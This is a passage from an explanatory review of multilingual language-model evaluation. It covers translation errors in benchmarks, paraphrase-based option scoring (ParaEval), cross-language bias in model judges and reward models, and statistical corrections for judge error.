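Another way to measure the effect of mistranslation is to leave the questions uncorrected and compare those that contain translation errors with those that don't. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, using machine translations of five English tests into European languages. They had language models mark the translation errors. After adjusting for faults in the English original and for whether the tested model had answered the English version correctly, they found that translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points.

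In one French question, for example, "wrong" in the moral sense became "faux", which means false. A Slovenian math problem changed feet to meters, which spoiled the calculation. The estimate is uncertain because even the best of the error-marking models, GPT-5.2, often disagreed with professional translators about where the errors were. Thellmann and colleagues also found that the errors lowered scores but didn't change the ranking of models much. A badly translated test could therefore still help a developer choose between two models, even though it would mislead someone measuring the language gap.

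Some translation errors are easy to find automatically. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports a check that compared the numbers in nine translations of each problem. In that paper, one Chinese version omitted the phrase that limited the number of vacant apartments, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. A model that read this version correctly would be marked wrong in any answer format.

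### Training two models on the same content

There was no way to know from these studies how large the gap should be. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried to create a case where it should be zero. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, some on English web text and others on a Spanish translation of the same text. Each language had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and both tokenizers put about the same amount of text into each token.

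The researchers mainly used option-likelihood scoring, so their results don't apply directly to letter scoring, where the model is given the wording of each option but can choose an option without assigning its wording a high probability.

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%, a gap of 5.3 points. When both models had to write their answers, which were marked by exact match, the English model scored 33.1% and the Spanish model 33.2%, leaving almost no gap.

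This comparison makes option-likelihood scoring look worse than it is, because the prompts differed as well. The likelihood test used the English cue words "Question:" and "Answer:" even for the Spanish model, and gave no solved examples. The written test gave five solved examples in the model's own language. The likelihood gap fell to 4.0 points with Spanish cue words, and to 1.8 with five solved examples as well. About two thirds of the original gap therefore came from the prompt. Low scores also leave less room for a gap, so the written test does not prove that the models know equally much.

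The usual correction for long answers is to divide an option's log-probability by its length. In the original test, this widened the gap from 5.3 points to 5.9 with length counted in characters, and to 8.0 with length counted in tokens.

### Giving every option its best wording

Janeiro and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the particular wording of the options. In one English question about relationships between species, the model gave the right option, "parasite-host", a log-probability of −4.2. It got the question wrong because it gave "mutualism" a higher one, −3.6. Yet it gave "parasitism", another name for the right answer, a log-probability of −0.5.

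Their method, ParaEval, has a language model write up to five other wordings of each option, and keeps the one that the tested model finds most probable:

score(aᵢ) = max over j of log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q).

Here q is the question, aᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the original wording of option i, and aᵢ⁽¹⁾, aᵢ⁽²⁾ and so on are alternative wordings. The option with the highest score counts as the answer. The wrong options also get alternative wordings. If only the right answer had them, its extra chances to score highest would raise accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points.

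Averaged over three training runs, the gap on ARC-Easy fell from 2.3 points to 0.3 for the smallest models. On MMLU, it fell from 2.7 to 0.5 for the smallest models and from 3.4 to 0.4 for the largest. Most of the change on ARC-Easy came from the English score, which fell from 72.3% to 70.5%, while the Spanish score rose by only 0.3 points. The model had rejected some of the English distractors because of their awkward wording. One read "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations". When it was shortened to "Genes can skip generations", it scored higher than the right answer.

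The best support for this explanation comes from an experiment that tested models only in English. The researchers translated the English training text into Spanish and back, then trained another English model on the result. It scored 2.3 points lower than the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy, the same as the gap between English and Spanish, and 4.4 points lower on HellaSwag. Under ParaEval, the ARC-Easy difference shrank to 0.1 points, and the model trained on the back-translated text led by 1.3 points on HellaSwag. Changing the wording of the training text can evidently produce differences as large as some language gaps.

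However, how completely the gap closes depends on the scoring rule. With scores divided by length, ParaEval left a gap of 2.5 points on ARC-Easy. When the researchers averaged over the wordings instead of taking the best one, the gap was 4.8 points, larger than it was without paraphrases. They chose the maximum to test whether a model recognizes a fact in any form. The average measures how well a model handles many forms, and the Spanish model did worse on that measure.

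Free-form tests have a similar problem, since exact match accepts only the wordings on the list of reference answers. Janeiro and colleagues added reference answers to two tests of general knowledge. For the smallest models, the gap on Natural Questions fell from 2.22 points to 0.03, and on TriviaQA from 6.12 to 4.36. But they also added five solved examples and cue words in the model's language to the prompts, so the longer lists may explain only part of the drops. Scores on Natural Questions were also very low, about 9% in each language after the changes.

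### Did the two models really know the same things?

The whole gap can be called a scoring error only if the models know the same facts equally well in both languages, and matched training only approximates that. Three language models rated 500 of the translated training documents, giving them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.4 for completeness. The strictest of the three gave about 4.2 on both measures. Some translations were cut short or too literal, so the Spanish models had slightly less to learn from. A filter also removed the translations that had failed outright. Even models trained on the same facts can learn them unequally well, because word forms and sentence structure differ between the languages.

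The argument can also become circular. Janeiro and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on TriviaQA to missing reference answers, partly because they expect the models to know the same things in both languages. Their better evidence is that scoring by a panel of three model judges reduced all the TriviaQA gaps to less than 2 points. This suggests that exact match had rejected many correct Spanish answers, though a small difference in knowledge may remain.

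Training differences can be much larger in ordinary models, whose developers don't give them the same content in every language. In the same study, a Spanish model trained on ordinary Spanish web text with Llama's standard tokenizer scored 14.3 points below the English model on ARC-Easy, with scores divided by length. A Spanish tokenizer reduced the gap to 11.8 points, and training on the translated English text reduced it to 5.9. More than half of the gap was gone before the researchers changed the prompt or paraphrased the options. Part of the tokenizer's effect may come from scoring, because a word split into many pieces tends to get a lower probability.

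ParaEval also removed much less of the gap in large, publicly available models. Janeiro and colleagues tested four of these, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, on up to four tests each. Across the 15 results, the average gap between English and Spanish fell by about a quarter, from 5.6 points with the original options to 4.3 with paraphrases. Llama 3.1 70B's gap on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, fell only from 7.3 points to 6.3.

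Five alternative wordings may be too few. Pooling paraphrases from three language models reduced Qwen2.5 72B's gap on ARC-Challenge from 4.4 points to 1.9, while using one model's paraphrases reduced it to 3.1. The larger pool made no difference for Nemotron 3 120B, whose gap stayed at 2.7 points.

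## Can another language model grade free-form answers fairly across languages?

A model judge can mark "Helsingissä" correct when the reference answer is "Helsinki", which most string metrics can't. But the judge has to understand the language of the answer, and it may understand some languages better than others.

Evaluators give judges two kinds of task. In the first, the judge is given the question, a reference answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply agrees with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes this method as standard for question answering. In the second, the judge is given only the question and the reply, and rates the reply from its own knowledge, often on a scale from 1 to 5.

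Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than grading it without one because the reference supplies the correct answer. A judge that can't name the organ that pumps blood can still match "Moyo ndio unaosukuma damu mwilini" to "moyo". Without a reference, a judge will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. This difference between grading with and without a reference also explains why Chandak and colleagues found that a very small judge with a reference could beat a very large one without.

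On standard short-answer tests, a language model that compares answers with a reference grades about as well as a human. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people marked 400 answers without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cohen's κ was 0.97 and 0.93 between the judge and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. However, judges sometimes ignore the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found one error in 30 verdicts, made by a judge that relied on its own knowledge instead.

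### What the prompt has to settle

A simple prompt for a judge might read: "Below are a question, a reference answer and a reply. Decide whether the reply gives the same answer as the reference. Ignore differences in wording. Write CORRECT or INCORRECT."

This leaves the judge to decide whether "heart" is an acceptable reply to a Swahili question, and a judge that reads both languages will probably accept it. The judge must also decide how to grade "Moyo, ulio upande wa kulia wa kifua" ("The heart, which is on the right side of the chest"), which names the right organ but puts it in the wrong place. In the Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian test described earlier, rejecting answers with false or extra detail lowered Mistral 7B's score by far more points in English than in Slovak, so this decision alone can change a language gap.

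Some answers are only partly right. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) prompts the judge to list the claims an answer needs, then choose between "INCORRECT", "PARTIAL" and "COMPLETE". The evaluator still has to decide how much credit a partial answer gets.

A language model used as a judge can reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model compared answers to Korean legal questions with official answers and agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It tended to reject answers that were more specific than a short reference answer, and to accept generic ones that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

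Asking the judge for a written reason makes grading problems easier to find. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses three judges from different companies and takes the majority verdict. Each judge also justifies its verdict. During development, some lists of reference answers turned out to lack valid synonyms that many models had given.

### How a judge's errors change the gap

A judge's errors distort a score in the same way as a string metric's. If θ is the share of answers that are really right, and the judge accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

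judged score = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in English and 50% in language B. The judge accepts every right answer in both languages, but also 5% of the wrong answers in English and 20% of those in B. The English score is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81, and the score in B is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.60. The measured gap is therefore 21 points, although the true gap is 30.

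| Invented judge | English | Language B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 80.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Accepts 5% of wrong answers in English, 20% in B | 81.0% | 60.0% | 21.0 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers in both | 84.0% | 60.0% | 24.0 |
| Accepts 98% of right answers in English, 80% in B, and 5% of wrong answers in both | 79.4% | 42.5% | 36.9 |

Even a judge that is equally lenient in both languages shrinks the measured gap, just as lucky guesses do. When s and f are the same in both languages, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f.

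An overall agreement rate doesn't show any of this. The judge in the second row gives the right verdict on 99% of the English answers and 90% of those in B. Its errors in B all raise the score, adding ten points.

### Are judges more generous in some languages?

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight models rate the same content in 23 languages, using English questions and responses and professional human translations of them. Each question had a better and a worse response, and they analyzed the ratings of the worse one. Four of the models were general or specialized language models that gave scores from 1 to 5, with instructions in the language of the content. The other four were reward models, which developers train to score responses and use in training other models.

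The four prompted judges gave average scores of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. M-Prometheus, the only evaluator trained specifically to judge in many languages, gave chat responses 3.75 in Hindi, 3.18 in English and 2.59 in Italian. Among the reward models, languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores (rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text). Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages.

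These shifts matter most when an evaluator uses one pass mark for every language. With the pass mark at the median score, the reward models' pass rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Under one reward model, 23% of the safety responses passed in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that a judge model gives higher scores when it is less certain about the text. Languages whose text was harder for the models to predict did get higher scores. But scores still differed by language after they accounted for this, and within a single language, responses that were harder to predict often scored lower.

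For the prompted judges, some of the shift may come from the language of the instructions rather than the response. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open models rate mostly human-written texts, which should score well. Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's ratings by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's ratings fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so bad translations may explain part of these changes. But instructions can't explain the shift in the reward models, which receive none.

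The direction of the bias also varies. On question answering, Mehrabi and colleagues' judges rated English answers 0.25 points higher than answers in low-resource languages under the basic prompt, but 0.26 points lower when the instructions were in the language of the answer. Changing the prompt can therefore reverse the comparison, though these figures don't measure bias exactly because the questions weren't all the same across languages.

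Zhou and colleagues' judges never saw a reference answer, so their result may not apply to judges that compare replies with one. A reference gives the judge the same standard in every language, which should reduce the shift in scores between languages. The shift was also smaller on reasoning tasks, such as math and code, which have more definite answers. On those tasks, the reward models' largest difference in pass rates was 20 points, and the prompted judges' average score was 3.37 in English and between 3.31 and 3.57 in every other language except Hindi. But a judge that can't read a Yoruba reply properly may still mark it correct when unsure, even with a reference. None of the study's 23 languages has as little text as Yoruba, so we can't estimate the size of the effect in Yoruba from these results.

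### Matching answers in Latvian and Lithuanian

Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Judgment on Latvian and Lithuanian Short Answer Matching*, tested how well language models judge answers against a reference. They generated 502 Latvian and 690 Lithuanian questions from Wikipedia, each with a reference answer, and had language models rewrite the reference answers. Some rewrites kept the meaning but used synonyms, added names or other information, or turned the answer into an exclamation. Others made the answer wrong by changing a detail such as a date, or by replacing a key term with a related one, such as "President" for "Parliament". Seven open models then decided whether each rewrite matched the reference.

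The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the judges when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Judge and language | Right: names added | Right: exclamation | Right: synonyms | Wrong: detail changed | Wrong: related term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, Latvian | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Lithuanian | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Latvian | 96 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
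| Qwen2.5 7B, Lithuanian | 99 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Latvian | 69 | 82 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Lithuanian | 77 | 81 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, Latvian | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, Lithuanian | 100 | 68 | 30 | 71 | 58 |

Both Qwen judges and Llama 3.1 70B were nearly perfect. Llama 3.1 8B rejected every wrong answer but also many right ones, which would make any model it graded look worse than it is. Adding solved examples to its prompt raised its accuracy to at least 96% on every type. The same change made Mistral 7B more lenient, and it accepted about a sixth of the wrong Latvian answers and almost a quarter of the wrong Lithuanian ones.

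Mistral Nemo was reliable in Latvian but poor in Lithuanian, although the two languages are closely related. This result needs checking, because Kostiuk and colleagues also report an overall F1 score of 0.96 for Nemo in Lithuanian, but the percentages in the table imply a score of at most about 0.90.

Judges can have format failures too. EuroLLM 9B gave no readable verdict on 2,845 of the 3,012 Latvian answers until its prompt included examples.

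The study's results for large judges are encouraging, but the test is easy in some respects. Its wrong answers are edited copies of the reference rather than the vague or rambling replies that models give. Native speakers checked only a sample. The study also has no English condition, so it can't show whether a judge favors English or the other language when the two are compared.

### Choosing between two answers about an image

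In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 22 judges in 25 languages on questions about images. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and chose the better answer without a reference answer. They used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the English material and showed each pair of answers in both orders, because some judges favor whichever answer comes first.

On the main set, GPT-5 chose correctly 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, which tied for its lowest score. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, fell from 69.6% to 62.0%, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 50.2% to 40.1%. Most of the judges did worst in Kazakh, which has the least text of the 25 languages.

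Translation may account for some of these differences. When Laskar and colleagues used weaker translators, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%. They argue that the differences between languages are real because the judges kept the same ranking under every translator. But a poor Kazakh translation could lower every judge's score without changing the judges' ranking.

GPT-5's steady accuracy at choosing the better of two answers wouldn't show that it marks free-form answers fairly, because a judge that rated every Kazakh answer half a point too high would still choose the better one. Zhou and colleagues found reward models that usually ranked pairs correctly in both languages but passed far more responses in one than in the other.

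### Which languages have human checks?

Direct evidence comes from comparing a model judge's verdicts with those of native speakers, but few languages have such a comparison. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 checked the judge against people or reliable labels in at least one language, though not always in the languages where a check was needed. One paper built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it only in English.

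Eight of the papers had no such check. One of these used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, another used three models to mark Yoruba answers, and a third used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. No paper in the review covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. Mehrabi and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of translations in African languages, but not with human marks for answers in any of their 18 low-resource languages, which include Igbo, Amharic, Zulu and Wolof.

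Studies comparing model judges with native speakers have had varied results. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared their ratings of text in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The ratings correlated at 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and only 0.16 for correct use of Bashkir, and this last correlation could be due to chance. The judges also preferred GPT-2 to a much newer Russian model, while the native speakers preferred the newer model. Rating text in this way is harder than checking a fact against a reference, so the study doesn't show that model judges would fail at checking facts in Bashkir.

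One way around the problem is to give the judge only English text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) does this with round-trip translations like those of Skorobogat and colleagues. An evaluator could similarly translate free-form answers into English before marking them, but translation adds errors and may repair broken Swahili that a reader would have struggled with. Translating first agreed least with human ratings among the methods Mehrabi and colleagues compared, although those ratings were mostly of translations and summaries, where wording matters more than in a short factual answer.

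### How to check and correct a judge

To compare languages, an evaluator needs native speakers to mark a sample of answers in each language. These markers should follow the same instructions as the judge model and not see its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the markers. Two markers per answer are better than one because their disagreements show how much of the judge's apparent error is due to ambiguity.

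The sample gives estimates of s and f for each language. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the judged score p with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected score = (p − f)/(s − f).

In the example above, this gives (0.81 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.80 in English and (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50 in language B, which restores the 30-point gap. The correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test with n options is a special case, with s = 1 and f = 1/n. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers therefore raises scores as much as blind guessing does on a five-option test.

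The corrected score is only as good as the sample. If the judge marks N answers, and native speakers find m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones in the sample, the standard error is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/N + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f).

Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers in each language, and the sample for each contains 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If we treat the two languages as independent, the 95% interval for the gap in our example is about 23 to 37 points, which excludes the uncorrected 21. With only 20 wrong answers per sample, the interval is about 18 to 42, which includes 21, so we couldn't tell whether the judge had distorted the gap. Lee and colleagues suggest starting the sample with about ten answers of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most.

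Very small samples can produce impossible corrected scores. In the study of recommenders, one sample contained only three negative cases, and three of the four corrected scores were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. The two are most likely to be close in the languages the judge reads worst, so those languages need the largest samples.

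Reusing one sample for every model under test assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. The judge may be more lenient towards models that share its mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends a separate check for each pair of model and judge. A new prompt also needs a new sample, given how much prompts changed the ratings in Mehrabi and colleagues' experiments.

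For ratings, a simpler correction is to subtract each language's average deviation from the overall mean. Zhou and colleagues found that this reduced the difference in pass rates from 33.4 points to 11.6 on average. The correction works only when the content is the same in every language. If a model's answers really are worse in Yoruba, the subtraction would remove the gap the evaluator wants to measure.

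### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

Adding more judge models is cheaper than hiring native speakers, and it helps if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of the wrong answers in language B. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts only 10.4%. If all three accept the same wrong answers, they agree perfectly, but the vote still accepts 20%.

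Real judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, 100 people had already given their opinion, and Kohli took the majority as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

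k/(1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Many of these items are hard even for people, so judges should make fewer shared errors when they compare short answers with a reference. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging their verdicts can't help when all the judges reject a correct answer because the reference omits it.

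Judges may also share a bias towards particular languages. Nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' evaluators scored Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic among the highest, so a panel of these evaluators would keep much of the bias. The close agreement among the three judges in the news chatbot study doesn't rule out a shared bias.

Human markers don't always agree either. In an example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models scored a Thai bar exam answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6.0, while three human examiners scored it 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0. The examiner who gave it 1.0 did so because it omitted the decisive section of the law. The models' close agreement gave no sign of this dispute over what the answer was worth. The examiners would have to settle it before anyone could say whether the models' scores were right.
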